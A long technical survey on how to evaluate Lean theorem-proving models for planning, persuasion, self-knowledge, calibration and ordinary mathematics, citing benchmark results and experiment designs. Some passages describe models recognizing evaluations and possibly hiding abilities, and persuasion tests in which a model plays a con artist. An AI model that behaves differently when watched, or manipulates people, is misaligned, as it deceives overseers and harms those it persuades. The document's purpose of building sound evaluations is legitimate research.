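Planning is finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal under constraints on which actions are possible. Researchers usually test it in small artificial worlds, which they describe in a formal language called PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language). *ACPBench* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard definitions. A state s is a set of facts. Each action a has preconditions pre(a), facts it makes true, add(a), and facts it makes false, del(a). The action is possible when

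pre(a) ⊆ s

which means that all its preconditions hold. It changes the state to

t = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

which removes the facts that stop being true and adds the new ones. A sequence of actions is a plan if each one is possible when its turn comes and the final state contains every fact in the goal.

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) includes an example from Blocksworld, a standard world in which a hand moves blocks one at a time. A red block sits on a blue one, a yellow block sits on an orange one, and the goal is to have orange on red. The shortest plan has four actions: take yellow off orange, put yellow down, pick up orange, and stack it on red. If a model left out the second action, a checking program would reject the plan at "pick up orange", because that action requires an empty hand. GPT-4 wrote a six-action plan that also moved the red block to the table. The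 program accepted it because it follows the rules and reaches the goal.

A plan-checking program is a little like Lean's kernel in that it accepts any valid plan, however the model found it. But it only reads actions written in a fixed notation, and the model writes in English, so another program has to translate. That program can miss or mistranslate parts of a prover's plan.

### PlanBench, ACPBench and BoxNet

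PlanBench has eight kinds of task. One requires any valid plan, another requires an optimal plan, and the rest test related skills, such as predicting the result of carrying out a plan or repairing a plan after an unexpected change. The prompt shows a solved example with one action per line, which resembles the worked-examples condition. If the program can't extract a plan from a reply, Valmeekam and colleagues count the reply as wrong. An evaluator testing a prover should report these unreadable replies separately and add a translator for plans written as Lean lists.

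ACPBench splits planning into seven smaller tasks, set in 13 worlds. In one world, people swap possessions, and a question asks whether Zoe can trade her guitar for Dave's ice skates (she can). Harder questions ask whether a goal is reachable, or which facts must become true at some point in every plan. The questions are yes/no or multiple choice, so scoring is easy, but a model can get some right by guessing.

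In tests by Huan and colleagues, Qwen3-14B-Base scored 10.7 on the multiple-choice questions, where random guessing among four options would score about 25. A score this far below chance probably reflects answers that the scoring program couldn't read more than poor planning. Some of the large gain on ACPBench after training on mathematics may therefore come from clearer answers.

A newer version, ACPBench Hard, replaces the answer options with open-ended questions, 130 for each of eight tasks. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eleven general models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters on it. They found that two separate abilities explained the pattern of right and wrong answers better than one. The first, working out what an action does and whether it is possible, improved with larger models and longer reasoning. The second, working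 out what is reachable and what every plan must pass through, hardly improved.

In the statistical model that fitted best, the chance of a right answer is a product:

p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are the question's difficulty on each, and σ turns each difference between ability and difficulty into a probability. If the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2, the chance of success is their product, 0.18, and improving the first ability can't raise it above 0.2. If training on proofs damaged only one ability, scores could fall even on tasks that mainly draw on the other. Evaluations should therefore report a prover's results for each task, not just the average.

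Huang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to predict from a model's internal activity whether a proposed answer was valid. It was right 66% of the time on average, compared with 50% for the models' own judgements. So even a general model can contain information that its answers don't reflect, although extracting that information with a probe is a weaker achievement than using it to plan.

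In BoxNet, the model must give a complete plan for several agents on a grid to move every coloured box to a target of the same colour. Each agent can handle only the boxes in its own square. BoxNet is part of *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025), a library of over 100 programs that generate new problems at adjustable difficulty and check the answers. An evaluator can generate problems after a prover's release, so the prover cannot have seen those exact problems in training.

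BoxNet's problems are hard. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-14B-Base solved 3.8% of them at pass@1 and 34.0% at pass@1024. A prover built from this model could lose all of the base model's ability on BoxNet, and its pass@1 score would be less than four points lower. To measure a loss, an evaluator would have to make the problems easier or allow many more attempts per problem.

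### Saturation, memorization and missing provers

The strongest general models have caught up with specialized planning software on standard problems. According to *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), GPT-5 solved 205 problems, about as many as the planner LAMA, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 233. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on the same base model as DeepSeek-Prover-V2, solved 157. This is some evidence that the base model could learn to plan, but it doesn't show whether the prover can. But *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that GPT-5 solved only 34% of a set of Sokoban puzzles, in which a player pushes boxes along corridors.

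High scores can also come from familiarity. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) argues that Blocksworld can be solved by following paths in a graph and rebuilding the goal tower from the bottom up, so one well-practised procedure might be enough. To check for this, PlanBench includes versions that replace the names of objects and actions with misleading words or random strings. In a similar comparison in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, GPT-4.1 fell from 20 solved problems to none, while Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231. GPT-4.1 may have memorized solutions, or it may have relied on what the words mean. Provers should attempt both versions. Because they have practised so much with symbols, they might lose less than the models they were trained from when the familiar words are removed, though this is a guess.

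Another weakness of ACPBench is that developers can easily raise a model's score by training it on similar questions, which anyone can generate. Kokel and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way, and it matched much larger models and improved even in planning domains it had not seen.

These studies don't include models that specialize in formal proof, such as Lean provers. Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 models trained for reasoning, Cheng and colleagues trained two general models on mathematics and code, and Huang and colleagues tested only general models.

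### Why agent tasks mix planning with tool use

Many recent tests of planning give a model tools, such as commands for reading files or running programs, and let it work on a long task. The model must then plan, but it must also write every tool call in exactly the right format. Suppose a task needs n calls, each valid with probability c, and one invalid call ends the attempt. A model with a perfect plan succeeds with probability

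cⁿ

If each call independently has a 95% chance of being valid, a model has a 36% chance of making 20 valid calls in a row. Most systems let the model retry after an invalid call, but retries don't help a model that almost never produces a valid one. Chung and colleagues found that Goedel-Prover-V2 almost never produces valid calls, so it would fail nearly every such task even if it planned as well as its starting model.

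Tools can also make a model look better at planning, since one that can run programs might write a search program or call a planner like LAMA. Kokel and colleagues point out that reaching a goal does not necessarily mean an agent can plan.

The experiment by Huang and colleagues shows that tools may add little to planning itself. They ran models in an agent program that let the models keep notes on which states they had visited and which had led nowhere. The setup worked for eight of the eleven models, but for seven of those eight it gave no better overall accuracy than ordinary step-by-step reasoning. An agent test would have produced no usable measure of planning for the other three models.

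An evaluator can separate the two abilities by giving the prover and its starting model the same set of problems in four forms.

| Form | What the model does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Written plan | Reads the rules, starting state and goal, and writes the whole plan as text | Planning |
| Written steps | Writes one action at a time and receives the new state as text | Planning and use of feedback |
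| Given plan | Receives a correct plan and carries it out with tool calls | Tool use |
| Full task | Plans and acts with tool calls | Both |

The model has no tools in the first two forms, and a program checks the actions it writes. The three prompting conditions apply here as well, so that a plan written in Lean isn't scored as a missing plan. If the prover writes plans as well as its starting model does but fails to carry out a given plan, its failure on the full task comes from tool use. If it can carry out a given plan but writes bad ones, the failure comes from planning. If it fails at both, the evaluator can't tell from the full task which failure matters more and has to rely on the separate scores.

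The form of the test in which the model writes its steps as text matters most for safety. The checker reads each action the model writes, carries it out, and returns the result as text. Anyone could write a short program that does the same with real software, so a prover that plans well in text could act on its plans even if it cannot call tools.

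## Tests of persuasion and self-knowledge

A program can't check whether an argument changed someone's mind the way it can check the steps of a plan. Measuring persuasion therefore takes people, usually many of them, because one conversation moves the average person only a little. Self-knowledge can be easier to measure. A prover can predict whether its own proofs will succeed, and the predictions can be scored by checking the proofs in Lean.

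### How a persuasion experiment works

Participants first rate how far they agree with a statement, such as a proposed policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then assigns them at random either to a conversation with the persuader or to a control conversation about something neutral, and afterwards they rate the statement again. The persuasive effect is

effect = (average final rating after persuasion) − (average final rating after the control conversation)

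Participants are assigned to conversations at random, so the two groups are alike on average in everything except the conversation. The control group also accounts for changes unrelated to the persuader, such as people thinking harder about a question the second time they see it.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used this design to compare six general models with several groups of people. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. The first three concerned ten UK policy proposals, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI system. The control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a non-political topic. The table gives effects in points on the 100-point scale.

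| Human persuaders | Number | Effect against control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters who returned after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They still lost after coaching in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations.

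Speed and volume seem to explain most of the AI's lead. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of about 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. This suggests a simple first check for a prover: counting the factual claims it makes about the topic, since a prover that answers a question about housing policy with lemmas makes none.

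Attitudes are easy to change on a questionnaire, so the fourth experiment measured donations. Participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 canvassers from a company that had raised money for Save the Children, or with a control chatbot, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence.

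Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human effect, and they detected no effect on a new donation. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers by text, so the results may not carry over to a persuader whom the listener already knows.

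*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), however, pooled earlier studies that compared messages written by models and by people, and found almost no difference in persuasiveness on average. But the studies varied a great deal, and the 2026 experiments used newer models in long conversations. An evaluator testing a prover should also use conversations, because a single written message could understate how persuasive the model is.

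### What further training does to persuasion

Nobody trains a prover to persuade, so any change in its persuasiveness would be a side effect. The best evidence on how much training after the initial stage can matter comes from a larger study of general models, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models talk with 76,977 people in the UK about 707 political issues. Using ten times more computing power in initial training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points in persuasiveness. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage. Outsiders can't see what that later training rewarded, so they can't tell whether the gain was deliberate.

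The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive. They fine-tuned two open models, with 8 and 405 billion parameters, on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment. This added 0.26 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. For their second method, they trained a version of GPT-4o to predict how much a reply would change the listener's view, had the open model write at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and sent the one with the highest prediction. This added 2.32 points on average and raised the small model from roughly 6 points to 9, level with one of the GPT-4o versions.

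The second method does not change the model that writes the replies. It resembles pass@k, with a prediction of persuasiveness in place of Lean, so the small model must already have been able to write the better replies. Part of the skill lies in GPT-4o, which chose among them. Still, a prover that persuades poorly with its first reply might do noticeably better with a selector like this one. A thorough evaluation would report scores with and without a selector for both the prover and its starting model.

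The researchers had first trained their open models on 100,000 ordinary conversations so that all of them could hold a discussion. Without this step, testing a prover would mostly measure whether it can still converse. Testing it after the step would measure its arguments more fairly, but the extra training might itself restore or teach some of the ability being tested.

Persuasiveness and accuracy can also move in opposite directions. Selecting replies lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points, while fine-tuning on persuasive conversations raised it by 4.9 points without making the models more persuasive. Even if a prover persuaded as well as its starting model, the evaluator would still need to check its claims for accuracy.

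### How many people a test needs

The number of participants depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. For two groups of equal size, the usual formula is

n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

where n is the number of people in each group, σ is the standard deviation of the final ratings (how widely they spread) and δ is the difference to detect. The 1.96 corresponds to the 0.05 significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, which means that the experiment would detect a true difference of size δ four times out of five. With an assumed standard deviation of 25 and a difference of 3 points, n comes to about 1,090.

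Showing that a model persuades at all is much easier than testing whether the prover persuades less well than its starting model. Detecting an effect of 8 points against the control group would need only about 150 people per group. For the harder test, the evaluator can compare the two models directly, because the control group's average cancels out when one model's effect is subtracted from the other's.

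A study designed to detect a 3-point difference would probably detect a change as large as the gap between the two versions of GPT-4o. It would detect a change of 2.32 points, the average gain from selecting replies, only about 58% of the time. Detecting a 1-point difference would take about 9,800 people per group. With 1,090 people per group, the 95% range would extend about 2.1 points either way, so an evaluator who found no difference could not rule out a loss of 2 points.

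Adjusting for people's first ratings reduces the number of participants needed, because those ratings predict their last ones. If the correlation between the two is 0.7, the 3-point test needs only about 560 people per group. Donations vary more than attitudes, so measuring them takes more people. If half the participants gave their whole bonus and half gave nothing, the standard deviation would be 50 and the same test would need about 4,360 people per group.

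Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) did not calculate a sample size in advance. They recruited as many people as time and money allowed, aiming for about 1,000 conversations with each human group. Participants earned about £12 an hour. At that rate, 14-minute conversations with 2,180 people would cost about £6,100, plus pay for the time spent on questionnaires. A comparison of two models needs no human persuaders, who were a large expense in the 2026 study.

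The most likely problem with running such a test on a prover is that participants will leave. Between 3.5% and 5% of participants in the 2026 study dropped out after being matched with a persuader. Many more might do so if a prover answers in Lean, and those who stay would be unusually patient. The evaluator should ask everyone for a final rating, including people who end the conversation early, and keep them all in the analysis. For people who never answer, the evaluator can use the 2025 study's cautious assumption that their view did not change.

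### Simulated listeners and model judges

Many researchers replace the human listener with a language model, which is far cheaper and allows tests that would be unethical with people, such as attempted fraud. In the game MakeMePay, the tested model plays a con artist and tries to get another model to donate money. In MakeMeSay, it tries to get the other model to say a secret word without noticing.

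Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine such tests on the same 15 models and compared the rankings. Seven models came first on at least one test. For the eight tests that gave stable results, the average rank correlation was 0.25, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Random variation was too small to explain the disagreement, so the tests cannot all be measuring the same thing.

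Some of the disagreement comes from refusals. In one test, the model has to write a paragraph in support of a false claim. GPT-5.6 Sol scored badly because it corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs. When it argued as asked, it convinced the listener 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% for all the models. Dementaviciute and colleagues conclude that a persuasion score reflects both a model's ability to persuade and its willingness to do so.

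That mixture could mislead in the opposite direction with a prover. Suppose the starting model refuses 40% of such tasks and succeeds at 60% of the rest, for a score of 36%. If training on proofs stops the model from refusing, the prover might attempt every task and succeed at 50%. Its score would rise by 14 points even though its arguments had become worse. Refusals therefore need a separate count, as do unreadable replies. Dementaviciute and colleagues leave unreadable replies out of the average, which is reasonable for general models but would inflate the score of a prover that often replies in Lean.

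General ability also affects scores. One of the nine tests, in which a model argues for a subjective opinion, ranked the 15 models in nearly the same order as IFEval, a test of instruction following, with a correlation of 0.91. A prover that lost some of its ability to follow instructions would probably score lower on that test even if its arguments were as good as before.

Simulated listeners are also poor stand-ins for individual people. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used posts from ChangeMyView, an online forum where people invite others to argue with them and mark the replies that changed their minds. They paired 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful ones to the same posts and asked eight models, playing the original poster, whether each reply would change their view. The measure of agreement was Cohen's kappa,

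κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e the rate expected by chance. Half the replies had succeeded, so p_e is 0.5. The models' kappas ran from 0.079 to 0.178, which means that they matched the human outcome 54% to 59% of the time when coin tosses would have matched it 50% of the time. They also agreed with one another much more than with people, so adding more models to the panel would not fix the problem.

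*Ψ-Bench* (2026) reports much better results from the same kind of forum label. Its model judge's scores separated successful human arguments from unsuccessful ones well. One possible reason is that this judge rated whole dialogues, which may have included the listener's reactions, whereas Chen and colleagues' models had to predict the reaction from only the post and one reply.

Judging which of two arguments is more persuasive may be easier. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a model judge matched the majority of human raters 72% of the time, while pairs of human raters agreed with each other only 56% of the time. This is a respectable result, but the ratings are people's opinions about which argument is persuasive, and people can be wrong about what would persuade them. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) simulates a listener that breaks each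 message into separate claims and updates a network of linked beliefs before replying. It also includes experiments with 171 people, but one group had only 24. With a standard deviation of 25, groups of that size can reliably detect only shifts of about 20 points or more.

Tests that don't need human participants can identify a prover that can no longer argue at all. An evaluator can run them under the same three prompting conditions as the conversation tests, read the replies, and pay for human participants only if the prover writes readable arguments. Dementaviciute and colleagues' 15 models include Qwen3-32B, the starting model of the larger Goedel-Prover-V2, so an evaluator could compare the two by running the prover through the same tests.

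### Four kinds of self-knowledge

A model might accurately describe what it is but not what it can do, or the other way round. The table separates four abilities that people often group as self-knowledge or "situational awareness".

| Ability | Example question for a prover | What settles the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing facts about itself and its situation | Can you run Lean in this conversation? | How the evaluator set up the test |
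| Predicting its own behaviour | If someone asks you for a birthday message, will you reply with Lean code? | The replies it then gives |
| Calibration | How likely is Lean to accept your proof of this theorem? | Lean |
| Recognizing tests | Is this request part of an evaluation? | Where the request came from |

The best-known early test of the first ability is the Situational Awareness Dataset, which Laine and colleagues published in 2024. According to *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025), it has more than 13,000 questions in seven categories. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) lists some of the things they test, including whether a model knows facts about its training and use, can recognize its own writing, and can follow instructions that require knowledge of itself.

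The questions are now two years old and could be in the training data of newer models. Comparing a model before and after proof training is also difficult because the training changes some of the correct answers, a problem most tests avoid. "Which company trained you?" and "Did you write this passage?" have different answers for Goedel-Prover-V2 and Qwen3-32B. If the prover still describes itself as Qwen, a marking scheme written for Qwen would wrongly count that as retained knowledge. The evaluator has to write separate answers for each model and calculate forgetting only on questions whose answer stayed the same. DeepSeek-Prover-V2's starting model was not an assistant, so it may have had no settled description of itself to lose.

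### Predicting its own behaviour

A model might predict its own behaviour by using some access to its own workings, or by guessing from what it has read about language models in general. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these. They trained one model to predict features of its own answers and a second model to predict the first one's answers from examples of them. The first model did better on simple tasks but not on more complex ones. Its advantage on the simple tasks suggests that it had information about itself that the examples did not supply.

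Other researchers have asked a similar question to the one about provers, whether models notice what training has done to them. Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me About Yourself*, fine-tuned models on examples of a habit, such as choosing risky gambles or writing insecure code, without describing the habit. When asked about themselves afterwards, the models tended to describe it correctly. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested access to internal states more directly by inserting the pattern of activity for a concept into a model and asking whether it noticed anything unusual. The best models at Anthropic, where Lindsey works, named the concept about 20% of the time. Some general models therefore have this ability, but it is unreliable.

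Provers suit the Betley experiment well because training gives them strong habits without describing those habits to them. An evaluator could ask a prover how often it replies in Lean to ordinary questions, then ask it 200 ordinary questions and count the Lean replies. Goedel-Prover-V2's loss of tool use allows another test. If the model predicts that it would use a search tool correctly, its prediction fails to reflect one of the largest changes that training made to it.

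The prompt should not tell the model that it is a theorem prover, because a model that knows nothing about itself could then guess that it writes Lean. As a control, the starting model should also predict the prover's behaviour from a description of the prover's training. If its predictions are as accurate as the prover's own answers, the prover did not need special access to itself to give them.

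### Recognizing a test

*Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* points out that a model that realizes it is being evaluated might behave differently or hide abilities, which could affect every other measurement. Researchers can ask a model directly whether a conversation is a test, or search its written reasoning for remarks that it is. Searching the reasoning misses models that notice the test but don't mention it.

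In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported that a model's rate of recognizing tests rose from 2% to 20.6% during training aimed at its capabilities. This is an example of an ability growing during further training that did not target it. The result does not establish how much of the rise was new ability and how much was a greater tendency to show it.

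It is uncertain whether training on proofs would have a similar effect. A program marks every task in a prover's RL, which might train the model to respond as if its answers will be marked. But almost every task has the same form, so the model gets little practice in telling tests from ordinary requests.

An evaluator could mix real requests with test questions and ask the prover to say which is which. A natural score is the AUROC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test question as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real request. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The evaluator has to rename Lean theorems first, because names such as `imo_1981_p6` in miniF2F reveal the source, and a prover could score well just by reading them.

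### A calibration test for provers

A forecaster is well calibrated if the things it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. This is unusually easy to test when Lean checks the proofs.

The closest published test used a general model. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. The conjectures were in geometric analysis, which uses differential equations to study shapes. The model gave a probability for each and then attempted them all. The researchers removed 13 that were already solved or badly stated. The average forecast for the other 87 was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but the model found 9.

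Khaitan and colleagues scored the forecasts with the Brier score,

B = average of (p − y)²

where p is the forecast and y is 1 for a solution and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. The model scored 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time. Its ranking of the problems was better, with an AUROC of 0.714. It solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least 75%, and 5 of the other 70. But nine successes are very few, and a standard approximation gives a 95% range for the AUROC of about 0.52 to 0.91, so the evidence that the model could tell its easier problems from its harder ones is thin.

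Some features of the study would need to change for a prover. The model chose its own problems, so it made no forecasts below 50%. The effort spent on each problem was not fixed, so it is unclear exactly what the model was forecasting. Translation was also a problem, because two of the model's solutions exploited the absence of conditions that the researchers' versions of the conjectures should have included. A prover can avoid the translation problem by forecasting whether Lean will accept a proof of one exact formal statement, whatever the statement was meant to say.

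A version for provers could run as follows.

1. Collect about 500 new Lean statements of varied difficulty that compile in the version of Mathlib the prover learned. Make about 50 of them false, so that an honest forecast for these is close to zero.
2. For each statement, ask the prover in a fresh conversation how likely one attempt is to succeed. Limit the reply to a few hundred tokens, because a model that can reason at length might find the proof first and then report it as a forecast.
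3. In separate conversations, have the prover attempt each statement 16 times with a fixed token limit, and let Lean mark the attempts.
4. Do the same with the starting model.

If a share s of the attempts at a theorem succeed, the average squared error for a forecast p is

(p − s)² + s(1 − s)

The second part is luck, which no forecaster could remove. If a prover gives itself a 90% chance of proving a theorem and then proves it in 4 of 16 attempts, its error is 0.61, of which 0.42 comes from the bad forecast and 0.19 from luck.

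The Brier scores of a prover and its starting model are not directly comparable, because they prove different shares of the theorems and a forecaster has an easier time when nearly everything succeeds or nearly everything fails. The evaluator can correct for this with a skill score,

skill = 1 − B / (r(1 − r))

where r is the model's overall success rate. Always forecasting r gives a skill of 0, and perfect forecasts give 1. Khaitan and colleagues' model comes out at about −2.8.

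Skill would also reveal a prover that still forecasts like its starting model. On miniF2F, pass@32 was 14.3% for Qwen3-32B, the starting model, and 87.7% for Goedel-Prover-V2. If both forecast a 14.3% chance of success on every problem, skill would be 0 for the starting model and about −5 for the prover, because the prover's ability rose while its forecasts stayed the same.

A prover could forecast its own results fairly well just by telling easy theorems from hard ones, so good forecasts alone would not prove self-knowledge. The evaluator should therefore tell the starting model the prover's overall success rate and have it forecast the prover's results too. The prover shows self-knowledge only if its own forecasts are better. It may also need help to produce a number at all, so the evaluator should accept a forecast written as a Lean definition or comment. If the weights are open, the evaluator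 can instead ask the model whether its proof will pass and read off the probability it assigns to "yes".

Nobody appears to have published this test for a specialized prover, though some theorem-proving systems already request similar judgements. *VERITAS* (2026) prompts a model to estimate the probability that each of several unfinished Lean proofs can be completed in a few more steps, and to answer 0 if the remaining goal is false. *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (2025) instructs the model to return an empty answer if it decides that a theorem is unprovable. Saving these answers and comparing them with Lean's results would provide a rough calibration test with almost no extra work.

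*Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean* (2026) instead estimates the chance of success with a simple statistical model outside the prover, based on the number of attempts so far and how they failed. These estimates would be a useful baseline for the prover's own forecasts, particularly after a few failed attempts, when there is some evidence to base them on.

The reports on Goedel-Prover-V2 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which cover only formal proof, contain no results on persuasion or the other kinds of self-knowledge either.

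## What provers score outside formal proof

Researchers have published a few scores for provers on tasks other than writing Lean proofs, though nearly all of them are mathematical tasks. Most of the scores come from papers about something else, such as a new proving system or problem set, so the experiments tend to be small and have few controls.

### Ordinary mathematics

The most direct comparison comes from *Towards Solving More Challenging IMO Problems via Decoupled Reasoning and Proving* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2025). Liang and Song's team gave ordinary competition problems to Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B, a small version of Kimina-Prover, and to its starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. With a suitable prompt, the prover solved problems in ordinary language instead of writing Lean. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

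| Test | Starting model | Kimina-Prover | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, pass@1 | 83.6 | 78.7 | −4.9 |
| AIME 2024, pass@1 | 16.7 | 11.0 | −5.7 |
| AIME 2024, pass@4 | 33.3 | 24.1 | −9.2 |
| AIME 2024, pass@8 | 43.3 | 32.0 | −11.3 |
| AIME 2024, pass@16 | 46.7 | 40.9 | −5.8 |

The prover kept about 94% of its starting model's score on MATH, so specializing in Lean left most of its ability to do ordinary mathematics intact. The small loss is probably real, because it is well above the standard error of the starting model's score, which would be about 0.5 points on the full test of 5,000 problems and 1.7 points on the common subset of 500.

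The AIME results are weaker evidence. With only 30 problems, the standard error at 16.7% is 6.8 points, more than the drop at pass@1. The four AIME rows also use the same problems, so they are not independent signs of a decline.

Liang and colleagues may also have scored the two models differently. The starting model's AIME scores correspond to 5, 10, 13 and 14 problems out of 30, but none of the prover's scores correspond to a whole number of problems. The most likely explanation is that the prover's scores are averages over many samples and the starting model's come from a single set of answers. If so, some of the gap could be luck, since a model that averages 11.0% would solve five or more problems in about one run in five.

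The starting model was already specialized in mathematics, and Harmon and colleagues found that it had lost a large share of its ability in logic and science during that training. The Kimina-Prover comparison uses this model as its baseline and tests only mathematics, so it does not measure the prover's abilities in other subjects.

### Whether the reward caused the decline

Liang and colleagues blame the decline on RL that rewards a model only when Lean accepts its proof. They argue that this teaches a prover to break goals into trivial pieces that Lean's automatic tactics can finish, which weakens its ability to find a real strategy.

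The researchers' main illustration is a problem from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad, which asks for every function f on the integers such that f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)). They sampled three attempts from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B. In one, the prover substituted dozens of values into the equation and passed the results to an automatic tactic. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model, instead proposed a series of lemmas showing that f must be linear and that its slope must be 0 or 2. Gemini's plan is clearly better, but the two models have different origins, so the comparison doesn't show what RL did to DeepSeek-Prover-V2. Finding that out would have required giving the problem to the same model before RL.

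The Kimina-Prover comparison has a similar gap. "Distill" in the prover's name means it learned from the outputs of a larger model, so it probably never received Lean's reward directly. Its decline could come from imitating many Lean proofs, which would happen even without RL.

Testing the claim would take three versions of one starting model. The first would get only SFT on Lean proofs, the second would also get RL rewarded by Lean, and the third would get RL in which a judge marked the ordinary-language reasoning as well. If Liang and colleagues are right, the version rewarded only by Lean should lose more of its ordinary mathematical ability than the other two.

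The closest thing to this test is *MathAdv* (Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues, 2026), a set of 321 university-level problems in 13 fields. Yuan and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 (the predecessor of DeepSeek-Prover-V2) before SFT, after SFT and after RL. Besides proving theorems in Lean, the models had to calculate answers to 81 problems in ordinary language and, for 293 problems, choose the most useful theorem or method from a list. The table gives the percentage correct on each task.

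| Model | Lean proofs | Calculated answers | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, base | 1.3 | 25.9 | 53.1 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, after SFT | 9.1 | 32.1 | 32.5 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, after RL | 11.3 | 37.0 | 33.9 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, after RL, with proof search | 16.6 | 42.0 | 38.7 |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 10.6 | 4.9 | 21.2 |
| Goedel-Prover-DPO | 11.3 | 4.9 | 19.5 |
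| InternLM2-Math-Plus-7B | 13.1 | 39.5 | 64.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.3 | 66.7 | 75.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.6 | 64.2 | 82.9 |

RL with rewards from Lean did not lower either ordinary-language score. The score for calculated answers rose from 21 of 81 problems to 26 after SFT and 30 after RL, although with so few problems this could be chance. The multiple-choice score fell by more than 20 points during SFT and barely changed during RL.

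The row with proof search gives a rough idea of how noisy the scores are. Proof search builds Lean proofs step by step, so it should not affect answers in ordinary language, yet both ordinary-language scores are about five points higher in that row. If the model is otherwise the same, five-point gaps can arise without any training. That is too much noise to credit RL with an improvement, but the drop in multiple choice is about four times as large as those gaps.

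These results are evidence against the explanation Liang and colleagues propose, but they don't rule it out for Kimina-Prover. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 is an older model with a different training history, and RL could do more damage to a prover that reasons at length before writing a proof.

Even the drop in multiple-choice scores may not reflect a loss of knowledge. The prompt gave the original theorem-proving problem before the question, and the model had to reply with a single letter in parentheses. A model just trained on proofs might well start proving the theorem instead, which the marking program would count as a wrong answer. Scores did not fall on the questions with calculated answers, where the procedure was more forgiving. It allowed up to five attempts per problem and used a second model to judge answers that didn't match the expected form.

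The same doubt applies to the two versions of the original Goedel-Prover, the predecessor of Goedel-Prover-V2. They calculated only 4 of the 81 answers correctly, and their multiple-choice scores are close to the 20% that guessing would give if every question had five options, as the published example does. They may know very little mathematics that they can express in words, or they may have replied in Lean, which would score zero even with the right number because the final answer had to be in a marked box. Liang and colleagues looked for a prompt that got Kimina-Prover to answer in ordinary language, whereas Yuan and colleagues gave every model the same prompt. Reading a few dozen of Goedel-Prover's replies would probably show which explanation is right.

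InternLM2-Math-Plus-7B, a mathematics model that can also write Lean, proved more theorems than either version of the original Goedel-Prover and scored about three times as high on multiple-choice questions. A model can evidently reach this level of skill in Lean without losing the ability to answer questions in words.

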